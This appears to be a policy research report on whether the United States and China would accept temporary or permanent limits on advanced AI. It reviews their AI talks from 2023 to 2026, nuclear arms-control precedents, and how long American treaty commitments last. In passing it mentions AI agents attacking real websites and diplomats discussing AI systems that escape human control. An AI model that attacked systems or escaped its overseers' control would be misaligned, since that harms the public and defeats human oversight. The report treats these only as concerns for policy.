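Officials responded more as the proposals became milder. A prohibition that might have lasted forever drew no official answer, while a call to slow down for a year or two drew replies from a president, a Treasury secretary and two Chinese ministries. The three cases don't show how much the limit's length mattered, because other things changed at the same time. Amodei had more influence than the Future of Life Institute, AI agents had recently attacked real websites, and the two presidents were due to meet on 24 September.

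The same slowdown can make each country suspect that it would benefit the other. Trump said in September that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, according to Guancha. Chinese newspapers said the slowdown would keep China behind. Both complaints can be partly right, because Trump was attacking the slowdown itself, while the newspapers were mostly attacking the measures attached to it. Removing those measures would answer some of Beijing's complaints but strengthen Trump's.

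Amodei combined pacing with containment, so China's reply doesn't show how it would treat an even-handed pause. The closest proposal to that was Anthropic's call in June for the major laboratories worldwide to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A university centre doesn't speak for the government, but its response suggests that dropping the chip controls would not be enough to make Chinese readers trust an American company's motives.

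Anthropic had also damaged its credibility in China a few weeks earlier, in May, when its *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Tang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, said the plan to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months was meant to protect the company's profits. Chinese readers had therefore seen Anthropic argue for a lasting American lead before it argued for a slowdown.

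A government could run a fairer test by offering its rival the same limit it would accept itself and saying what would happen to chip controls while the limit lasted. Neither government had publicly made such an offer when Amodei wrote. Neither has had to answer a formal offer of a permanent ban, so it is not yet known whether Beijing would reject one as lock-in or Washington would reject one as surrender. The Center for American Progress proposed an easier test, in which American officials would brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack, take questions, and then ask outright whether China was open to slowing AI development in response to genuine security threats.

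## What the two governments have agreed in talks since 2023

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since November 2023 and have agreed on a few things, but neither government has formally offered the other a cap on the technology. The agreements are stronger evidence of willingness to accept limits than speeches are, because both sides had to consent. They are also very brief, and most appear only in readouts, the short public summaries of a meeting that each government writes separately.

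### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi held the first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. Both governments announced afterwards that officials would meet to discuss AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel between the two capitals. The two countries agreed to create one almost three years later.

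American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to four people who attended, the large American delegation arrived with high hopes and wanted to talk about AI systems that escape human control. The Chinese officials dismissed this concern as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as another American effort to hold China back.

The choice of delegates may have made this more likely. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the United States sent technical experts, led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Diplomats were likely to find trade restrictions easier to discuss than the behaviour of future models.

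Neither government's public account of the talks revealed that the two delegations had disagreed about whether runaway AI was worth discussing. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recalls that Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", while Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Beijing also said it had objected to American restrictions, and Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China.

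Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations or restrictions" on a capability as "a trap". Sullivan did not distinguish lasting limits from temporary ones, so although his remark resembles the lock-in objection, it is no reason to think that Beijing would trust a short limit more. He also said that Chinese officials expected less from artificial general intelligence than Americans did, and that its extreme risks therefore seemed abstract to them.

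Beijing also had a fair reason to bring up chips, since American export controls were already a one-sided limit on Chinese AI. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in artificial general intelligence, or as unaware of its risks, as its officials claim. He thinks China is behind because its laboratories lack computing power, not because it chose a different path. The named witnesses are all American, however, and the Chinese delegates might remember the meeting differently.

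### The Lima statement and the silence after it

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, soon after the Democrats lost the presidential election. Both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, they also affirmed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima statement calls only for a person to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI could still analyse radar signals or recommend targets, although some reports describe the statement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

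Both governments put the statement on keeping humans in control in writing, but only as a political commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two sides negotiated when and how to announce it, not whether to follow it. Each government favored human control for its own reasons, and neither made its promise depend on the other's.

Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" and urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them far more laissez-faire about AI and not particularly interested. Neither government has publicly withdrawn the statement, and CCTV still included it in a history of the talks in October 2026. But the official dialogue stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers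 had let more than two years pass after Geneva.

### Why the talks resumed in 2026

The Trump administration became interested in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May.

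Lizzi C. Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. This is a selfish reason for wanting talks, which makes it more believable than a general concern for humanity.

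The two governments described the Beijing summit differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun saying the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. About a week after the summit, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that Beijing had given no time frame and Washington had issued no similar statement. The American trade representative said the two sides had not discussed chip controls.

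### September's matching texts

The September talks came closest to producing a common text. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, where Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reports in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

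The White House published its account late the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed to set up the incident channel. China's foreign ministry used almost the same words, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House wrote "SI" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the ministry kept writing "AI".

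The matching texts did not settle how the channel would work. In the October CCTV programme, Kevin Rudd, global president of the Asia Society, said he understood that the channel was already running. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, published in November, describes only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. Both accounts could be right if officials have named contacts but not decided which issues the channel will cover.

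Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a market crash or an intrusion that used AI, and who would be at each end of the line. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo said the channel could be useful when relations were tense, but its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

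American and Chinese commentators often compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet officials signed a memorandum on the hotline in June 1963 and had it working by August. As far as the public can tell, the AI channel is based on about one sentence from each government. The channel does not limit AI development, but it could support a limit, because a government that detected a suspicious training run could ask about it before retaliating.

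Trade officials appear to be in charge of the dialogue. On 8 October, a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman suggested asking the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides were preparing the next round within their framework for trade consultations. Having trade officials in charge gives the talks senior leadership, which may help them last, but also makes it easier for either side to trade a promise on AI for one on tariffs or minerals.

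### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new chip restrictions. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

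The Chinese readout did not mention chip restrictions, although Chinese officials had insisted on discussing them in Geneva. This may be because Beijing now cares more about AI risk than it did in 2024, but it also wanted Trump's goodwill, and its ministries were protesting against the restrictions separately. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop a spiral of new export controls, which gave Xi a reason to keep the summit friendly.

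The US government had not published its own account when that article appeared, and American officials instead described the outcome in interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimum limits on AI. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, says he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application.

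Bessent was more specific in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi's phrase about human control could cover it, but he had used the same phrase in July about AI in general, so it does not confirm Bessent's account.

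The day before he announced joint guardrails, Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, by which he probably did not mean arrangements with Xi. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) records that he also repeated "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference. He seems to want rules for the AI race rather than a limit on it.

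United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue will take place on 27 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | In writing? | Do the two accounts match? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | Yes, in separate readouts | Broadly | None |
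| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an interest in more talks | Separate readouts, no joint text | In tone, but each side listed its own complaints | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, as a political commitment | Yes | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold government talks on AI | By Beijing; American officials only spoke about it at first | Partly: Bessent stressed non-state actors | None |
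| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | Yes, in separate texts | Almost word for word, apart from "AI" and "SI" | None, only a date for the next exchange |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Beijing: closer coordination on AI risks. Trump: joint guardrails. Bessent: humans in major military decisions | Only Beijing's general statement | No | None |

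### Why none of the promises has an end date

None of these agreements caps the capability of AI. The only restrictions are on how armed forces use it, and none has an end date. Because the promises so far have required little sacrifice, the lack of end dates is not enough to conclude that both governments are comfortable with permanent limits on how AI is used.

The two governments gave up almost nothing in the Lima statement, because neither wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war. The statement has no end date, and including one would have been strange, since it would have implied that a machine might take over the decision later. The commitment is still not permanent in any strong sense, because it is political and either government can drop it at any time.

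Neither government can check that the other is keeping the promise. An inspector inside a nuclear command centre might see an officer with the authority to refuse a launch, but could not easily tell whether the officer would ever overrule the computer. Fearon's theory predicts that when a deal cannot be enforced, governments will sign a vague agreement or only talk about monitoring, and most of this record fits that prediction.

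The understanding that Bessent described could require both sides to give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants an "AI-first" force for a similar reason. Waiting for a human could slow either side down. It is therefore telling that this is the promise for which neither government has published a text.

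Bessent's wording also keeps the burden low, since it covers only major operations and requires only that a human be "involved". CCTV relayed a CNN report that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer discovered the mistake on closer review, just before they acted. Bessent's rule would not have prevented the error, because people were involved throughout.

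In their trade truce, by comparison, Washington and Beijing chose short, renewable terms for promises that required both sides to give up money and leverage. They first agreed to the truce for one year and later extended it to January 2027, and China suspended some mineral export controls only until November 2026. Outsiders can check these promises by seeing whether ships arrive and tariffs fall. A fixed term also keeps pressure on the other side, so the two governments might have chosen one even if they trusted each other.

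If the two governments treated AI as they have treated tariffs, they would be more likely to accept a renewable pause than a permanent ban. The analogy is limited, because a lapsed tariff deal can be revived, but a country that secretly built superintelligence during a pause might never need to negotiate again.

### Whether to ask for more

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay modest. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to share ways of testing models and reducing a few specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with building weapons. Each side would take the precautions it thought wise, without bargaining or waiting for the other to do the same, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". The talks would exclude export controls, and the two sides could turn to red lines later, once they had restored some trust.

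The Geneva meeting supports much of this advice, since the discussion there made no progress once it turned to chips. Unofficial talks also support it. Brookings and Tsinghua have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant, says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Experts who compare tests could also develop a common way of measuring capability, which any cap would need.

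However, parallel action cannot produce a mutual pause. Bessent rejected a pause because he said China would not stop, so he would have to know that China was stopping too before he agreed to one. If each government does only what it would have done alone, neither learns whether the other would give something up in return. The modest talks could meet their goals for ten years without testing whether either government would accept a limit.

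Others have proposed asking for more. Triolo wants the two governments to agree on red lines for matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire as wanting safety agreements that would probably restrict Chinese AI development to some extent and would also put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Unlike the Brookings proposal, McGuire's would require both governments to restrict development, so their answers would give some evidence of their willingness to accept a limit. But he also wants tighter chip controls and the largest possible American lead, and Beijing would probably see an offer with those terms as the kind of trap Sullivan described.

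McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, and Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even if they are right about a treaty, the two governments would lose little by discussing, within the technical talks, what evidence each would need to believe that the other had stopped a training run. Answering would not commit Beijing to stopping anything or require Washington to give up its lead.

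Some observers suspect that China is using the talks to stall. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, says Xi's goal at the summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay helps China if it uses the time to develop its own chips. But American laboratories are also free to keep building during the talks, and Washington tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. So far the talks have not required either country to slow down.

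## How the two states treated earlier limits on nuclear weapons

Both governments have had to respond to formal offers of lasting limits on nuclear weapons, which they have not yet had to do for AI. Their responses give some idea of how a government interprets the length of a limit proposed by a rival. The Soviet Union is also relevant, because it was behind the United States in nuclear weapons when the first proposal came in 1946, and because Washington learned to distrust pauses from dealing with Moscow.

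### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed permanent international control of the technology. According to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an Atomic Development Authority would have controlled all nuclear production and research, held all the technical information and inspected continuously. It would have made decisions by majority vote outside the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Most of the voting countries sided with Washington. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working.

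Moscow would therefore have had to open its mines and laboratories and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the scheme had broken down halfway, the Americans would have kept the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. On 19 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made an early form of the lock-in objection, saying that the secret of atomic energy could not stay with its holder indefinitely (N.Z. Press Association, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*).

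Gromyko made a counter-proposal the same day, when the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021) describes it as a convention under which every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months. Gromyko said at the end of July, a week after rejecting the American plan, that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

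Neither proposal had an end date. The two sides disagreed about the months or years before a ban took full effect, when one side would already have disarmed or opened its laboratories and the other would not. A permanent ban on superintelligence could begin in the same way. If inspectors entered Chinese data centres before the United States lifted its chip controls, Beijing could make Gromyko's complaint without objecting to the ban itself.

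The Soviet refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union was already working on an atomic bomb, which it tested in 1949, and a government determined to have one would have turned down a fair plan too.

### China and the "nuclear monopoly"

China made the lock-in objection more fully in 1963. That July, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had no end date but still allowed underground tests. On 31 July Beijing accused the three powers of trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly and bind the hands" of countries under nuclear threat. This wording comes from Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963), a hostile source, but the Chinese government used almost the same words in its own statement a year later.

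Premier Zhou Enlai explained the objection to African visitors that September, in *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963). He said the three powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they had "already gotten the essential data". They could go on making, storing and using nuclear weapons, while countries that signed without having any would lose the right to them. (The treaty did not in fact forbid anyone to own nuclear weapons, but a country making its first bomb would have found it harder to test underground.)

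Zhou also expected the treaty to restrain some countries for longer than others. He called the end of atmospheric testing a "temporary halt" and said the Americans were preparing a test site in the Pacific in case they wanted to resume. A country without the bomb would have had much less testing to resume. A country that is behind may therefore see the same limit as permanent for itself and temporary for the leader, and changing the official end date might not remove that suspicion.

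Beijing's alternative went much further than the treaty it refused. In the text that Peking Review (1963) printed, China proposed that every country destroy its nuclear weapons and missiles, stop all tests, and "disband all the existing establishments" for nuclear weapons research. This would have been a permanent ban on research as well as weapons, and a ban on superintelligence would probably cover research too. But China had no bombs to destroy and little reason to fear that the nuclear powers would agree, so outsiders can learn very little about its real preferences from the offer.

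China also had a more private reason to reject the treaty, because it was less than 15 months from testing its first bomb, which it exploded above ground in October 1964. An Indian foreign ministry analysis from January 1964, in the Wilson Center's digital archive, records that Beijing had warned Moscow not to accept obligations on China's behalf that would stop it from making the bomb. The three powers may not have realised how close China was, and so may have underestimated how much it would lose from a permanent limit. Two days before Beijing's statement, the American negotiator Averell Harriman said Khrushchev had told him it would be "a long, long time" before China had any important nuclear capacity.

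On the day of its first nuclear test, China said in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that it aimed to "break the nuclear monopoly". It complained of the nuclear powers, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." In a July 2024 paper, the Chinese Foreign Ministry still explained the bomb as a way to break a monopoly.

China's rejection of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to explain by a wish to get the bomb first. China could have joined as one of the five nuclear states the treaty recognises, those that had tested by the start of 1967, while almost every other country had to renounce that status. Instead, the *People's Daily* called the treaty a "nuclear fraud" jointly hatched by the United States and the Soviet Union, in a commentary translated in Peking Review (1968). China still regarded the treaty as a conspiracy in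 the 1970s, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, an article by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Limiting the treaty's initial term to 25 years did not prevent the lock-in objection.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The best-known nuclear precedent for the stalling objection is the testing pause before the 1963 treaty. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each stopped testing, without a signed agreement or inspectors, while their diplomats negotiated a test ban in Geneva. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for one year at a time, as long as the talks made progress. In August 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. That December Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but said he would give notice first.

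On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 nuclear tests over two months. It blamed Western military preparations during the Berlin crisis, and tests by France, an American ally that had never joined the pause in testing.

President Kennedy gave the American view in a broadcast the following March, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months while American and British diplomats negotiated in good faith. By his count, the Soviet Union had trailed 16 to 20 in tests of roughly a megaton or more before the series, and led 30 to 20 after it. He admitted that the series had not in itself given Moscow nuclear superiority. But the United States would not be ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union, even though he had authorised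 underground tests within days of the series starting.

Kennedy also explained why he couldn't keep the United States ready to test in case the Soviet Union broke another pause. In a free society, he said, the best scientists won't concentrate on an experiment that may never take place, and large laboratories can't stay on standby until another country breaks an agreement. He concluded that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

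His account is partly self-serving, because he was announcing tests of his own. He mentioned neither the French tests nor Eisenhower's declaration that the United States was free to resume testing. It is also unclear whether Moscow intended from the start to break the pause. In the government records in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an American official estimates that the Soviet Union had been arranging the logistics of its tests since the spring of 1961. If so, it may have entered the pause sincerely and changed its mind more than two years later. The official thought Soviet design work had continued since 1958, but this broke no promise, because the pause covered only explosions.

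A pause in training large AI models could have the same loophole, because researchers could keep designing models and be ready to train at full speed the day it ended. In the same records, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, says his main worry about a permanent test ban is that it wouldn't stop the Soviets from preparing another series of tests, which might begin several years later. So a longer limit doesn't remove this problem, and may give a cheater more time to prepare.

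American officials still considered some limits acceptable. In the same broadcast, Kennedy offered to sign a permanent ban on all tests if it included proper verification. Later that month, in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (1962), he said that inspectors must be able to visit a limited number of sites to tell explosions from earthquakes. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada during talks with Moscow, but in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) he ruled out "again accepting an indefinite moratorium".

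In the summer of 1963, Kennedy agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, a permanent treaty that China denounced. It required no inspectors, because the powers could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, and it left out underground tests, which were much harder to identify. The United States accepted this permanent limit less than two years after an unverified pause in testing collapsed, but only for tests it could detect. An equivalent for AI might be a lasting cap on training runs too large to hide, with no limit on smaller ones.

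### Why China changed its mind

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as a recognised nuclear state, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) calls it the cornerstone of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But Beijing hesitated over how long the treaty should last. Its initial term ended in 1995, when members would have to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. In September 1992, according to a record published by the National Security Archive, American officials expected difficulty in persuading China to support an indefinite extension. They thought China was afraid of taking a different position from most developing countries. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, and China accepted the decision.

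China endorsed a complete test ban in October 1993, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996), but it kept testing while diplomats negotiated one. After a test in August 1995, the ministry's *Statement by the Spokesman of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1995) claimed that China had shown "utmost restraint". China tested again on 8 June and 29 July 1996, began a moratorium on 30 July, and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September.

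The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty also has no end date. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty provides for monitoring stations and on-site inspections, and that a member may withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests. China wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions but settled for a clause that lets a conference, held as often as every ten years, reconsider whether to allow them. The treaty has still not come into force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999.

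The simplest explanation for China's change is that it already had the weapons it needed. China said in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), which announced its last test, that it had built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". Zhou had accused the three powers of giving up tests once they had enough data, and anyone could have made the same accusation against China in 1996. In terms of Powell's theory, a test ban was by then much less likely to shift power sharply against China. But this explanation doesn't account for the timing very well, because China had had the bomb for almost 28 years when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

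Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, thought arms control could require a real sacrifice from China. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (2009, first printed in 1996), he judged that China had the technical capacity to double or triple its nuclear forces, but that its arms-control commitments were among the things that might prevent this. In his 2008 book *Social States*, he argued that threats and rewards could not explain why China accepted the test ban. He thought its leaders were largely concerned about their image and did not want China to be seen blocking a popular treaty.

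*China and the CTBT Negotiations* also supports the reputational explanation. It says China announced an end to its testing partly to reassure other countries that it would sign the treaty on time, and partly to fit in with a worldwide trend towards cooperation. In 1992, however, concern for the opinion of developing countries made China reluctant to support a permanent limit. A Chinese government that wanted these countries' approval might support or oppose a ban on superintelligence, depending on whether they saw it as protecting them or holding them back.

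*The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, a dissertation on China's nuclear forces, found no evidence of a fundamental change in how China deployed its weapons. It predicted that China would keep a modest force because its leaders believed a small one was enough to deter an attack. If they never wanted a much larger arsenal, they gave up less under the test ban than Johnston supposed, and a mild concern for reputation could have been enough to make them sign.

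Chinese leaders may also have learned from their arms-control experts, who had increasing contact with foreign specialists from the 1980s onwards. Johnston doubted this in another article from 1996, *Learning versus Adaptation*, because he thought China had mostly adapted, finding new ways to pursue the same goals. CGTN's account is closer to learning. It says China realised in the 1980s that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was good for peace, but a state broadcaster would be unlikely to attribute the change to calculation. If experts did change their leaders' minds, China's AI scientists may have more influence in the long run than they seem to have now.

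China tested nuclear weapons until the last weeks of the test ban negotiations, so it probably wouldn't have signed before it had a force it considered adequate. But it could have stayed out of the treaty and kept testing, so concern for its reputation better explains why it signed at all.

### A ban before anyone has the capability

China accepted permanent limits on nuclear weapons only after it had built its own. A ban on superintelligence would stop every country before any has built it, which could make China either more or less willing to accept the ban.

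Beijing could be more willing to accept a ban on superintelligence because it would not give any group of countries a recognised right to the technology. The ban would apply equally to every country, like the total ban on nuclear weapons that China proposed in 1963. A permanent freeze at today's level of capability would be much more like the treaty China rejected that year.

When China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, it kept its nuclear weapons and could still deter an attack if another country broke the treaty. Under a ban on superintelligence, China would have no superintelligence of its own if an American laboratory secretly built one. The United States would face the same risk from Chinese laboratories.

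On balance, the difference favours a ban on superintelligence if both governments can verify it, because a country doesn't need to deter a superintelligence that nobody has. Without good verification, the difference probably counts against a ban. Either way, China's acceptance of nuclear limits in the 1990s is poor evidence that it would accept a ban on superintelligence, since China would have to stop while still behind.

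The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent for banning something before anyone has it. The United States and the Soviet Union promised, with no end date, not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and China joined in 1983. Orbiting bombs offered few advantages over missiles, so these countries gave up little. Giving up superintelligence would seem a much greater sacrifice to a government that expected it to bring wealth and military power.

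The Baruch Plan is mildly encouraging about American willingness to accept permanent limits on AI, because the United States proposed a permanent ban on nuclear weapons when it was the only country that had them. However, the plan's terms would have preserved the American advantage for a while, and the current US policy of seeking dominance in AI makes a similar offer seem unlikely.

These few cases can't establish how much the length of a limit matters, because they all concern one technology and differ in several ways besides length. China rejected a permanent test ban in 1963 and signed another in 1996, but by 1996 it had nuclear weapons, different leaders and better relations with the West, and the later treaty also covered underground tests. The 1958 moratorium was both temporary and unverified, so we can't infer from its collapse how a verified pause would have fared. *Keeping Pace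 with the Times* also questions whether arms-control theory based on the American and Soviet experience applies to China.

China would have had little reason to stop nuclear testing and sign the 1996 test ban treaty if it saw no value in agreements that would limit its own forces. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) notes that American experts often say it sees none. One of the paper's examples is Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official in Trump's first administration, who called the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" to reduce nuclear risks.

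## Whether an American commitment would outlast the president who made it

Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt American promises. Since 2001, American presidents have withdrawn from three arms treaties that the Senate had approved, a nuclear deal with Iran, and a climate agreement that the United States and China had joined together. Trump must leave office in January 2029. If he promised China a limit on AI, the next president might drop it, and the legal form of the promise would affect how easy that was to do.

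### Who can make a promise and who can end it

An Article II treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. According to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide prepared for Congress, senators can attach conditions, and the president can't ratify the treaty without accepting them. Senators might insist on a narrow definition of superintelligence, for example. If a condition changed what the United States had to do, China would have to accept it too.

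The Constitution doesn't specify who can end a treaty. In practice presidents do it alone by giving the notice the treaty requires, often three months to a year. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to President Carter's decision to end the American defence treaty with Taiwan. Carter ended it as part of opening relations with Beijing, so Chinese officials have known for decades that a president can end a treaty without the Senate.

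A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in both houses rather than two thirds of the Senate. Congress can approve a finished text, as it did with the North American trade agreement NAFTA, but more often it authorises the president in advance. A president can usually withdraw from such an agreement without Congress, unless the law that approved or authorised it restricts him. In 2018 the Justice Department concluded that Trump could withdraw from NAFTA without asking Congress. Some scholars disagreed, but no court had to decide because he replaced the agreement.

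A required notice period can keep a commitment in force until after an election. By law, the United States must give a year's notice before leaving the World Health Organization. Trump announced a withdrawal in 2020, and Biden cancelled it before the year was up. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left. Congress can also force an exit that a president doesn't want. In 1986 it overrode President Reagan's veto of a sanctions law that ordered the government to end an air services agreement with South Africa.

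A president can make a sole executive agreement or a political commitment without anyone's consent, but the executive agreement can cover only matters within his own constitutional powers, such as commanding the armed forces. He or any successor can also end either one without consent. Ending an executive agreement may require some notice, while a president can drop a political commitment the same day.

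None of these forms automatically gives the government power over AI companies. Mulligan notes that many binding agreements have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A president who promised China a halt might therefore need Congress to pass a law enforcing it, even if the president could make the promise without Congress. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, adds that Congress can override a treaty in domestic law, although the United States would then be breaking its international obligation.

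### Do treaties last longer?

A president has to use time and political favours to secure a treaty, so a foreign government may take one as a sign that he is serious. In 2002 Vladimir Putin wanted a formal treaty for the new cuts in nuclear weapons, and President George W. Bush agreed, though he had preferred something looser.

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested whether treaties last longer than congressional-executive agreements. Nyarko applied survival analysis to data for 1982 to 2012 from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of agreements, to estimate how likely an agreement was to drop off the list in any given year. An earlier draft, which compared treaties with executive agreements generally, covered 7,966 agreements. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after Nyarko allowed for other influences, such as who was president when the agreement was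 signed.

The main difficulty is that presidents choose the form of an agreement. They may use treaties for promises they already expect to last, in which case the Senate's consent wouldn't be what makes those promises last. Statistical controls can't fully remove this problem, because State Department records don't measure a president's sincerity. The choice of form is still useful evidence for a government deciding whether to trust an American promise, but it only shows the intentions of the president who signs, and Beijing would also worry about later presidents.

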